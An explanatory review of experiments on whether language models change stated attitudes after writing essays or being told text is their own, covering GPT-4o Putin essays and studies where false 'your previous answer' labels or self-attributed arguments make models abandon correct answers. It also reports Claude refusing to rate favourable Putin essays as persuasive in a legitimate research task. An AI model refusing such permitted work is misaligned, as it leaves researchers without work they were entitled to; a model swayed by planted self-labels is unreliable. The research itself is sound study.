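People who argue aloud for a position often come to agree with it more than people who only hear the same argument. A language model might show the same pattern, but after it writes an essay, only the text remains. If a model's own essay changes its answers more than someone else's does, the cause must be the essay's wording, its place in the conversation, its label or the instructions around it. An experimenter can vary each of these separately.

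### Speakers and listeners

The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King noticed that debaters assigned a side they disagreed with often shifted towards it. Joseph's master's thesis, *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, describes how they tested this in 1954. Participants first estimated how many commercial cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when a cure for the common cold would arrive. About a month later, some of them had to present arguments on these topics to others, while a control group received the same arguments passively. The speakers changed their estimates significantly more than the control group on cinemas and meat. Both groups changed about equally on the cold cure, though speaking tended to increase the confidence of those who had changed their estimates.

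The listeners heard the arguments but didn't have to deliver them, so their change in opinion is the baseline for exposure alone. Only the speakers' additional change could come from speaking.

However, their experiments did not hold the arguments perfectly constant. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that improvising a speech also changed opinions more than reading out a prepared one. Janis and King explained this by suggesting that improvisers convince themselves by thinking up new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith considered the evidence for this inconclusive, but if the explanation is right, the speakers had arguments that the listeners never heard.

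The advantage of speaking doesn't always appear. *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972) cites six studies that found it, then reports two experiments that mostly did not. Students who improvised a speech or a letter generally changed their attitudes no more than students who read the material. In the letter experiment, improvising changed attitudes more than reading only when students were also told to argue against the material.

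Expecting to argue for a position can shift people's opinions before they write anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students that they would write in support of either general or specialised college education. Before writing, they judged ten arguments from both sides and then gave their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favour specialised education, students assigned to support it averaged 12.0 and those assigned to support general education averaged 9.4. Some of what looks like an effect of writing may therefore come from being assigned a side.

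### Why the same tokens give the same answer

A person who gives a speech remembers giving it and may feel committed to it, but a language model has no such record outside its context. Once the model has written an essay, the essay is just more input. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each reply "becomes part of a future input".

Suppose a model receives instructions i, writes essay e, and then answers question x. Its answer y is drawn from p(y | x, i, e). Now suppose an experimenter opens a new conversation and supplies the same instructions, essay and question, with the same role markers (special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's). The weights and the list of tokens are the same in both conversations, so every answer has the same probability, although individual answers will still vary from run to run.

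Writing an essay leaves a model with no information, such as a plan, that it wouldn't also get from reading the essay. Models store intermediate results for each token as they write, to avoid repeating the calculation. But each result depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a model that reads the essay computes the same results.

Plans seem to work the same way. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama 3.1 70B tends to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. For example, they asked it to think of a food, then wrote the start of its reply themselves, "Haggis is". The model could often report afterwards that someone else had started the reply. They then replaced the stored results for the user's prompt with results from a prompt that asked about haggis. The probability that the model reported tampering fell below 1% in four of the five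 subject areas they tested. This suggests that the model had stored its plan in the results for the prompt, which it would compute again whenever it read the same prompt.

The argument can also be put as an average over all the essays the model might write:

average rating after writing = Σ p(e | i) × r(i, e)

Here p(e | i) is the probability that the model writes essay e when given instructions i, and r(i, e) is the model's average rating once both are in the context. Writing the essay determines which e is in the context, but r is the same function whether the model wrote e or an experimenter pasted it in. A label or a new position in the conversation changes the rating by changing the input to r.

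*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of classic attitude-change experiments in which Google's Gemma 2 played every participant. The participants' attitudes never changed when the model simply chose an action, but they did when it first answered questions in writing, because its answers became part of its context. The questions were based on a psychological theory and asked, for example, whether the person's beliefs and behaviour conflicted. The researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until they reproduced the human results, so this is not evidence that models change their attitudes in ordinary use.

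### When the contexts only look identical

Many models write out reasoning before they reply, and the user may not see it. Before a model writes an essay arguing against its own view, that reasoning might include a plan or a remark that it disagrees with the essay. *Context windows* describes a system that removes earlier reasoning from later turns. On newer Claude models, earlier reasoning can stay in the context, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If it does, an experimenter who pastes in only the essay leaves out part of the original context.

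Experimenters can't always put the reasoning back, because Anthropic encrypts it and ties it to everything before it. According to an Anthropic help page, changing an earlier message on affected accounts causes an error unless the user drops the reasoning. An experimenter who edits a label could therefore remove the reasoning from one condition and not from another. The simplest solution is to switch reasoning off, as Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues did in *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how models respond to arguments against their correct answers.

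Rounding causes much smaller differences. A computer that keeps only three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 to get 1,250, so the order in which it adds a long list of numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation between identical requests to changes in this order, which depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. The output can differ even if the model always picks its most likely token. These differences should mostly average out over many runs, since the load on a server doesn't depend on who wrote the essay.

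A replay can also differ from the original context because the tokenizer splits the same words differently, or because chat software inserts a new date or a stored memory.

### A ladder of conditions

An experimenter can find the source of an apparent effect of writing by starting with no text and adding one feature at a time. In this invented example, a model rates its support for a four-day working week from 0 to 100, and every essay argues in favour.

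| What comes before the question | Average rating | Change from the row above | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 30 | – | – |
| Neutral text of equal length | 32 | +2 | Having any long text in the context |
| Another author's essay | 44 | +12 | The essay's stance and arguments |
| The model's own essay from another session, unlabelled | 45 | +1 | Authorship, meaning how the model's text differs from the other author's |
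| The same essay, labelled as the model's own | 48 | +3 | The label |
| The same essay, in the model's own turn | 50 | +2 | Position |
| The essay written live | 50 | 0 | Anything the replay left out |

The first and last rows differ by 20 points. Another author's essay moves the model by 14 points, which is the exposure baseline. Of the other 6 points, 1 comes from authorship, 3 from the label and 2 from position. A researcher who compared only those two rows would attribute all 20 points to writing the essay.

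The last row should match the one above it, because the two contexts are identical. A gap larger than expected by chance would mean the replay was imperfect, and missing reasoning would be the first thing to check.

The comparison a study chooses can change its conclusion. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write essays about Vladimir Putin and used essays on a neutral subject as the control. In the invented example, that comparison would give an effect of 18 points, including 12 that another author's essay would also have produced. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested the intermediate comparisons. They gave models the same arguments with and without a note saying that the model had produced them in an earlier session, and the note increased the flip rate. They also tested arguments from other models, but they did not place the arguments in the model's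 own turn.

### Can authorship matter without a label?

A model can process its own writing differently even if nothing in the context names the author. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

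Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own text than on other text, whether the text appeared in the user's turn, in the model's turn or with no role markers. The gap was widest in the model's turn. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such gap.

These results make it plausible that the authorship and position steps are real, but they don't show that either one changes a model's opinions. A model can be more certain how an essay will continue without agreeing with it more.

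### Labels, positions and instructions overlap

Placing an essay in the model's own turn already implies that the model wrote it, so the label and the position convey some of the same information. If the own-turn essay without a label had produced a rating of 49, moving the essay before labelling it would have added 4 points and the label 1, instead of the 2 and 3 in the table. The total is 5 either way, but the split depends on which change is made first. An experimenter should test all four combinations of label and position before calling one more important than the other.

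A label also adds a sentence, which might change the rating whatever it says. A fairer comparison would attribute the same essay to another author in a sentence of the same length. The experimenter can also falsely tell the model that it wrote an essay by someone else. If the rating again rises by about 3 points, the label's effect doesn't depend on the essay being in the model's own style.

Moving an essay into the model's turn normally means adding a user's request before it, such as "Write an essay in favour of a four-day week". The assignment alone can shift opinions, as Greenwald found with students. The experimenter could keep the request in every essay condition, or measure its effect separately by asking for a rating before the model starts to write.

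### Matching the essays and using them again

The 1-point authorship step in the example is hard to interpret unless the two authors' essays are otherwise alike. If the model's essay is longer or better argued, the step will include the effect of length or quality. Nikeghbal and colleagues controlled length by requesting arguments of 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, and found that longer arguments changed more answers in some models and fewer in others. The same correction for length therefore wouldn't work for every model.

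The model's essay and the other text have to match in how strongly they argue, as well as in which side they take. A model that argues against its usual view may add caveats, which would make its essay milder than one by a committed supporter. Lehr and colleagues had a different model, Claude 3.5, rate essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. This is sensible because models tend to prefer their own writing when judging.

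The number of arguments may matter too. *Train to sustain*, a trial of workplace training methods, cites evidence that one or two arguments people produce themselves can persuade them more than ten supplied ones, even when the supplied arguments are rated higher in quality. The advantage shrank when people had to produce many arguments. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, suggests that people pick the reasons they find most compelling. A model might similarly write the arguments that most affect its own answers. Essays should therefore be matched on general quality, because matching them on how much they change the tested model's answers would remove the effect the authorship step is meant to measure.

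Even careful ratings can miss differences in quality, so it helps to have two models read each other's essays. Suppose model A moves 15 points after its own essays and 12 after model B's, while B moves 10 points after its own and 11 after A's. A's essays are more persuasive to both models, by an average of 2 points. The average advantage of a model's own essays is smaller:

[(15 − 12) + (10 − 11)] / 2 = 1 point

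A test of model A alone would have put the authorship effect at 3 points.

The experimenter should save each essay the model writes live and reuse it in every other condition that calls for the model's own text. A model asked twice for an essay will write two different ones, and one may be more persuasive. Suppose the effects of its essays have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 different essays in each of two conditions, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 2.5 points (8 × √(2/20)), which is too large to reliably detect differences of 1 to 3 points between conditions. Using the same 20 essays in both conditions removes most of this variation, because each essay is compared with itself.

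If the model refuses to write an essay on a topic, that topic has to be left out of every condition. Otherwise the model's own essays would cover only the topics it didn't refuse, which would bias the comparison. Festinger and Carlsmith criticised an earlier experiment on people for a similar problem. Larger rewards had persuaded more participants to argue against their own views, so the groups differed in who had agreed to take part as well as in the reward.

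## Does writing an essay change the attitude a model states?

After GPT-4o writes an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its ratings of him shift toward the essay's position by an average of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The psychologists who found this suggest that the model has something like a human self, because the shift is larger when the prompt offers a choice of which essay to write. Critics answered that the ratings also shift when the user supplies the essay. It is much less clear how much writing an essay adds to the effect of reading one.

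### Essays for and against Putin

Lehr and colleagues borrowed their method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel, according to Leon Festinger's theory, when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People can reduce this discomfort by changing their attitudes. Those who agree to argue for something they oppose often come to like it more. The change is usually larger if they believe they had a choice, and sometimes it occurs only then, because people acting under orders can explain their behavior by the orders.

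Their first study consisted of 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature off. Each went like this:

1. The user asks for an essay of about 600 words, to be used in a future experiment. The model can "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but the user already has a few essays of one kind and needs more of the other. The model wrote 50 favourable and 50 critical essays this way. In the remaining 50 conversations, it wrote about the normal distribution, the bell curve used in statistics.
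2. The user announces an unrelated task and tells the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin.
3. The model rates Putin's overall leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that the model's other ratings were not in its context.

Leadership ratings averaged 4.71 after a favourable essay, 3.91 after the unrelated one and 3.17 after a critical one. A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so GPT-4o's average rating was mildly positive after a favourable essay and mildly negative after a critical one. The other ratings moved in the same directions, although favourable essays raised the vision rating by only 0.11, which could be chance.

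Lehr and colleagues told the model to ignore the essay because a model might infer that a user who asks for a favourable essay likes Putin, and try to please that user. The ratings shifted anyway, but the essay was still in the context, so this doesn't show that the model had adopted the essay's view.

In pilot studies, GPT-4o rated Putin lower in some accounts than in others. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers ran one conversation from every condition in the same account on the same day.

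### Offering a choice

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the same wording as before. In the other half, the user told the model that it "must" write a certain essay and added a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

The table gives the shift in each rating, in scale points, compared with the control essay under the same wording. The second column averages the two control conditions.

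| What the model rated | Rating after control essay | Favourable essay, ordered | Favourable essay, choice offered | Critical essay, ordered | Critical essay, choice offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.8 | +0.51 | +0.72 | −0.48 | −0.74 |
| Effect on Russia | 2.9 | +0.96 | +1.52 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| Economic policies | 4.3 | +0.81 | +0.82 | −0.13 | −0.43 |
| Vision | 5.1 | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
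| Average shift | – | +0.59 | +0.79 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

Offering a choice reliably increased the shift in both directions on the four ratings combined, but the individual ratings varied. For leadership, choice increased the shift in both directions. For the effect on Russia, it did so only after favourable essays, and for economic policies, only after critical essays. It did not increase the shift in either direction for vision.

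About three quarters of the shift occurred even when the model had no choice of essay. The average gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays was 1.04 points when the model was told which essay to write and 1.39 points when it was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues point out that a shift without choice is unusual in people. They suggest that a second process may be involved, a "context window effect" in which favourable text about Putin makes further favourable text likely.

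Dissonance also does not easily explain which ratings moved. GPT-4o already rated Putin's economic policies slightly above neutral, yet favourable essays raised that rating by 0.8 points. It already rated Putin as bad for Russia, and critical essays lowered that rating by almost 0.6 points. A writer who argues for an opinion they already hold has little conflict to resolve, except perhaps when the essay is more extreme than the opinion. These shifts are expected if the essay affects the ratings simply as text in the context.

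### Why the effect sizes look enormous

Lehr and colleagues report their main results as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average ratings in two conditions, and s is their pooled standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average for its condition. For favourable essays compared with the control, d was 2.75 with a choice and 2.01 without, and for critical essays it was 1.83 with a choice and 1.37 without. Psychologists commonly call a d of 0.8 large, and Lehr and colleagues say their effects were larger than those in experiments on people.

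That comparison doesn't work, because s measures something different in the two cases. In the first study, favourable essays raised the leadership rating by 0.8 points and s was 0.44, which gives a d of 1.83. In a sample of people, s mostly reflects how much they disagree about Putin. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift of 0.8 points would give a d of 0.54. GPT-4o's ratings all come from one model, so s reflects how much its essays and answers vary from run to run. The closest human equivalent would be one person doing the experiment 50 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Making the model's answers less random would increase d even if the average ratings stayed the same.

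The pilot studies show that d can be a poor measure of the size of the shift. In one, the gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays grew from 2.4 points in the no-choice conditions to 2.9 in the choice conditions, while d rose from 5.9 to 18.8 because ratings in the choice conditions hardly varied. In another, every rating was 5 after one kind of essay and 4 after the control, so s was zero and d could not be calculated.

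The problem recurs in later work from the same group. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a choice between two names and measured how often they paired their own names with positive words, or with words such as "me". In two of the tests on GPT-4o, the average rates were 0.1% and 0.4%, compared with 50% for random answers. Although these rates are nearly identical, the values of d were very different, at −46.6 and −26.8.

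In the second Putin study, the effect size d is less misleading because the spreads were similar across conditions. For favourable essays, offering a choice raised d by 37% and the shift in scale points by 34%.

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, an article about the study, reports shifts of 1.5 points for leadership and 2 for the effect on Russia. Those are the gaps between ratings after favourable and critical essays, and the shift from the control rating for leadership was only about half as large. In the article, Lehr says that people's evaluations of a public figure don't typically move so far after 600 words. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same essays and questions and compare how many points their ratings shift.

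### Better essays or different instructions?

The model might have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays from the second study. Claude rated how highly the author thought of Putin's leadership, how positive and how clear the essay was, and how satisfying its argument would be to someone who shared the author's view. They had planned to ask directly about persuasiveness, but Claude consistently refused to rate favourable essays as persuasive.

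When written by choice, favourable essays were slightly more positive (6.41 out of 7, compared with 6.28 under orders) and critical essays were slightly less negative. Adjusting for Claude's ratings reduced the extra gap due to choice only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations.

This is good evidence against the idea that choice just produced clearer or more one-sided essays, but it doesn't rule out other differences in content that affect GPT-4o. The average clarity scores were all between 6.8 and 7, so they could hardly have shown a difference. Claude also didn't rate the essays about the normal distribution, so the check has no bearing on the main shift after writing about Putin. A stronger test would reuse each essay after both sets of instructions, as in the ladder of conditions described earlier.

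The instructions differ in more than whether they offer a choice. "I insist" is brusque, and it may change how the model interprets the user's wishes. One pilot, run through OpenAI's API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model), included a milder no-choice instruction in which the user said that the model had been randomly assigned to one kind of essay. Choice widened the gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays by 0.91 standard deviations compared with the order, but by 0.52 compared with random assignment. About two fifths of the apparent choice effect may therefore come from the wording of the order, though this is a rough estimate because each condition had only about 20 conversations.

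In a second branch of that pilot, the researchers asked the model to acknowledge that it had or had not chosen freely. GPT-4o often replied that it had no choice, even when the prompt had offered one. Lehr and colleagues note that these denials should have weakened the extra shift if it depended on a sense of having chosen. But the effect of offering a choice rather than giving an order was about the same as in the branch without the question (0.94 and 0.91). This suggests that the wording of the request matters more than whether the model says it chose freely.

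### Other leaders and other models

The researchers ran pilots on GPT-4o before the main studies, using essays on Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, with 10 to 20 conversations per condition. These pilots support the basic shift in attitude better than the effect of choice, although the Harvard article describes them as replications that confirmed the result.

In the first Xi pilot, leadership ratings averaged about 5.2 after the control essay, 5.5 after favourable essays and 3.3 after critical ones. Whether the model had a choice made no clear difference. The researchers then added a question that had the model acknowledge its choice, or lack of one, before it gave a rating. With this question added, the gap between favourable and critical essays was 2.0 points when the model had a choice and 1.0 when it did not. The model's reply became part of its context, so the reply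 may have contributed to the larger effect.

For El-Sisi, choice raised the rating from 4.3 to 5.0 after favourable essays but hardly changed it after critical ones. Two other pilots asked about Putin's leadership style and found no clear effect of choice, even with the added question in one of them. The main studies left that item out. The effect of choice therefore varies with the question, and the combined score in the main study may make the effect look more general than it is.

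Evidence from other models is less direct. In the Gemma 2 simulations by Matyas and colleagues, described earlier, attitudes changed only when the model first answered theory-based questions in writing. In one simulation, based on Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, a participant turns 48 pegs on a board for half an hour. An experimenter then offers the participant $5 to tell the next one that the task was enjoyable.

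Questions based on three competing theories all led to the human pattern. One of the theories was self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour without feeling discomfort. A human-like result from a model therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Gemma didn't change when it only acted, but this doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, because telling someone that a dull task was fun adds much less one-sided text to the context than a 600-word essay does.

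### What happens when the user supplies the essay?

In the two main studies and 12 pilots by Lehr and colleagues, the model never reads another author's essay about Putin, so the reported shifts can't be compared with the effect of only reading an essay.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made the missing comparison by repeating the first study three times, with the model either writing the essay or receiving it in the user's message. They ran one version through the chat website and another through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with tags that attributed the essay to the model or the user. In every version, the ratings of Putin followed the direction of the essay, whether the model or the user had written it.

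This is the most informative result in the dispute because it shows that GPT-4o's ratings can shift without the model writing anything. But it doesn't rule out that writing has an additional effect. The letter presents its results as bar charts and bases its argument on there being a shift in every condition. That would still be true if, for example, ratings shifted by 0.5 points after a supplied essay and by 0.8 after one the model wrote itself.

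Cummins, Elson and Hussey also didn't test the effect of choice, because they repeated only the first study, in which the model is told in every request that it can choose. They respond to the result about choice with an argument about how language models work.

### Does a context effect rule out a self?

Lehr and colleagues treat the context window effect as a rival explanation that predicts no difference between choosing and obeying. Cummins and colleagues reply that the context window isn't a hypothesis. Everything a model writes depends on the text in its context, and small changes in wording or formatting can alter its answers in ways that people find strange. Cummins and colleagues are right about this, because the phrases "freely choose" and "I insist" are also part of the context. A difference between their effects is therefore a context effect, and it can't demonstrate that the model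 has an analogue of a self.

The same argument can't rule out such an analogue, because any processes that worked like a sense of self would also have to operate on the text in the model's context. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* illustrates this with GPT-4o, which favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of word pairings on the ChatGPT website. Through the API, with no prompt identifying it, the figure was 53%, close to chance. A single line telling it that it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, and a line telling it that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%. The model's preference for whichever name it was given is real and consistent, even though one sentence in the context can reverse it.

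Two experiments show that information about authorship can affect a model's answers, so Cummins and colleagues go too far when they deny that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer. This tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. In *Who Flips?*, all seven models flipped more often when a note labelled an argument as their own. Neither experiment involved writing an essay.

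In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as human. In the original paper, they did describe GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and did write that the results do not indicate sentience. But they also concluded that the model had developed a human-like drive for consistency and a functional analogue of a self, and the choice effect doesn't establish either.

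The reply also reports new data that, according to its abstract, "invalidate" the critics' evidentiary claim. The abstract doesn't describe the design or give any figures. Data could refute the claim that authorship makes no difference by showing that GPT-4o's ratings move further when it writes an essay than when a user supplies the same essay, or that offering a choice matters only when the model writes the essay. Neither finding would contradict the critics' narrower result that a supplied essay can shift the ratings.

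## Does a text weigh more when the model is told it is its own?

In most experiments on this question, models gave more weight to an argument, rating or answer when the prompt said it was their own. Some models hardly respond to this label, while others adopt nearly any position labelled as their own. The label can make a model keep its current answer or abandon it, depending on which answer the labelled text supports.

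### An argument the model wrote itself

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal and colleagues had models argue against their own correct answers. They drew 2,052 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and tested each model like this:

1. The model receives a question and one of the wrong options. It has to write the strongest possible case for that option in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, without hedges such as "however". If it refuses, the researchers drop the item.
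2. In a fresh session, the same model answers the question normally. The test continues only if it answers correctly.
3. The user says that some reasoning supports another choice, shows the argument from step 1 and asks what the correct answer is, given this new reasoning.
4. The researchers run step 3 again with a note added. It tells the model that it produced the reasoning "in a separate earlier session when you were asked the same question".

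The argument is the same with and without the note. The researchers disabled the models' separate reasoning modes, although a model could still reason in its reply before answering. They also had the models always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the random variation between runs. The table averages over the four lengths. The last column is calculated from the flip rates and adjusts for rates near 0% or 100% having little room to move.

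| Model | Flip rate without the label | Flip rate with the label | Gain in points | Label multiplies the odds of a flip by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
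| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | 7.1 | – |

The label raised the flip rate in all seven models, but the two small Qwen models account for most of the average increase. The other five rose by about 3 points on average. Nikeghbal and colleagues note that the label had little effect on models that already flipped very often or very rarely. That is a good explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, which changed nearly every answer even without the label, but not for Gemma. Gemma started at almost the same flip rate as GPT-5.1, yet its rate rose by 0.9 points while GPT-5.1's rose by 7.0. Models therefore seem to differ in how much they respond to the label.

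Refusing more often to argue for wrong answers didn't make a model more resistant to the arguments it did write. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41% of these requests, more than any other model, but then adopted the wrong answer in response to nearly all of the arguments it had written. GPT-5.1 almost never refused and kept most of its answers.

### Does authorship matter without the label?

Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed each model unlabelled ten-sentence arguments by the other six. On average, models gave up 50.2% of their right answers after reading their own arguments and 48.6% after reading another model's. The 1.6-point difference is a fair estimate of the effect of authorship alone. Every model both wrote and read arguments, so differences in how persuasive or persuadable the models are should mostly cancel out, as they did in the two-model calculation given with the ladder of conditions.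 They may not cancel completely, because different models refused to argue for different items.

The results for single models went in both directions:

| Model | Flip rate after its own arguments | Flip rate after other models' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.3% | 15.5% |
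| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.7% | 13.6% |

Differences in argument quality don't cancel out in a single model's results. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the least persuasive arguments of the seven models and, as expected, was moved more by other models' arguments than by its own. GPT-5.1 was one of the three most persuasive writers, which may explain why its own arguments moved it more than other models' did.

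The paper's persuasiveness scores exaggerate this contrast, though. Each writer's score is the average flip rate among the other six models. GPT-5.1's score therefore excludes GPT-5.1, which is hard to persuade, and Llama's excludes Llama, which is the easiest to persuade. If all seven had written equally good arguments, GPT-5.1 would still have scored about 54% and Llama about 40%. Their actual scores were at least 57% and 24%. Llama's arguments were weak, but GPT-5.1's may have been only slightly better than average.

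Qwen3.5-4B provides the strongest evidence for a real effect of authorship. Its own arguments moved it 10 points more than other models' did, although it wasn't among the most persuasive writers. It also responded most to the label. But one model out of seven is weak evidence, and the result could still be due to something particular about its arguments.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in flip rates came from each factor. The model being challenged accounted for 76.7%, the model that wrote the argument for 12.0% and the subject of the question for 9.3%. The paper defines this measure only over pairs of different models, so the 12.0% reflects how persuasive each writer is to other models, not the effect of self-authorship.

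In this experiment, telling a model that it had written an argument had a larger effect on average than the model actually having written it. The researchers applied this label only to text the model had written, so they can't say whether a false label on another model's argument would work as well.

### One moral position, three sources

In their second study, Wang and Koch tested false labels without an accompanying argument. Eight models rated the same 78 moral dilemmas as before on a scale from 1 to 7. Wang and Koch then picked a rating that was not the model's most likely one and presented the dilemma again with a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." In other runs, the line attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant. The model replied with a rating and a short justification.

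The table shows how often the planted rating became more probable than the model's original choice. The last column, again calculated from the rates, compares the odds of this for the model's "own" rating with the odds for another AI's.

| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI | Odds ratio, model against other AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 49 |
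| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 4.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% | – |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 2.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 3.3 |

No model adopted the user's rating more often than a rating it was told was its own. This is striking because much research treats deference to the user as the main problem.

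Wang and Koch conclude that the source of a planted rating matters much less in newer models. In percentage points, this is clearly true of OpenAI's models, where the gap in adoption between ratings presented as the model's own and those presented as another AI's fell from 74 points in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.4. But newer models rarely adopted a planted rating from any source, which limits how large the gap can be. Measured by odds, the source has as large an effect on Qwen-3.7-Max as on DeepSeek-V3.2, which the paper counts as an older model. The paper also groups models inconsistently, counting Phi-4 as older in its first study and newer in this one.

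### The word "your"

The line about the model's previous answer contains both the directive "Note that" and the word "your", and either could cause the effect. Wang and Koch separated their effects on 20 of the dilemmas with four models. Their neutral line had neither and said only that an earlier response to the question was 3.

| Model | "Note that" and "your" | "Your" only | "Note that" only | Neither |
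|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 24.2% | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 32.5% | 35.8% | – | 10.0% |

For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" produced the full effect without "Note that". GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all four wordings. With all four models combined, removing "your" clearly lowered the rate, while removing "Note that" made no significant difference. Wang and Koch therefore attribute the effect to "your".

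The combined result mostly reflects the other models, because GPT-4o contributed only 31 trials with the full wording, compared with 120 from each of the others. In GPT-4o, which had by far the largest effect, dropping "Note that" cut the rate from 81% to 24%. "Your" matters in both models with a clear effect, but in GPT-4o it has most of its effect when the sentence also tells the model to take notice.

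### Does the adopted position last?

After each of these trials, Wang and Koch presented the dilemma again with the same line about the earlier rating, followed by an argument for the model's original choice. Seven models still favoured the planted rating in 26% to 47% of the trials in which they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. The source made no difference at this stage. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the adopted ratings whether the line had credited them to the model, the user or another AI.

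Wang and Koch interpret this as commitment, in which a model defends a position because it adopted that position a round earlier. Their procedure can't show that, because the second request didn't include the model's first reply, so the model had no record of having adopted a position. The figures measure how often the planted line still outweighed a counterargument on dilemmas where it had already worked once. To test commitment, the researchers would have to leave the model's first reply and its justification in the conversation.

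### Holding on to an earlier answer

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London did keep a model's reply in the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. In a second turn, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, and then gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was replaced by "xx".

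Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it was shown that answer and 32.5% when the answer was hidden. With no usable advice, it never changed a visible answer. When the advice contradicted its answer, it changed 39% of visible answers and 85% of hidden ones.

Some of the changes to hidden answers are ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard question. Making the answer visible stopped that variation, but Gemma's confidence in its first choice also rose by about 21 percentage points. Seeing the answer shouldn't have raised its confidence, because an answer the model worked out from its own knowledge adds nothing to that knowledge.

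When the researchers then told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, the advantage of the visible answer disappeared. A model weighing evidence should do the reverse, since only the other model's answer is new information. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and Gemma may have discounted the answer for that reason rather than because of who gave it.

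Kumaran and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that Gemma was copying whatever answer it saw. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always gets right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, but still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

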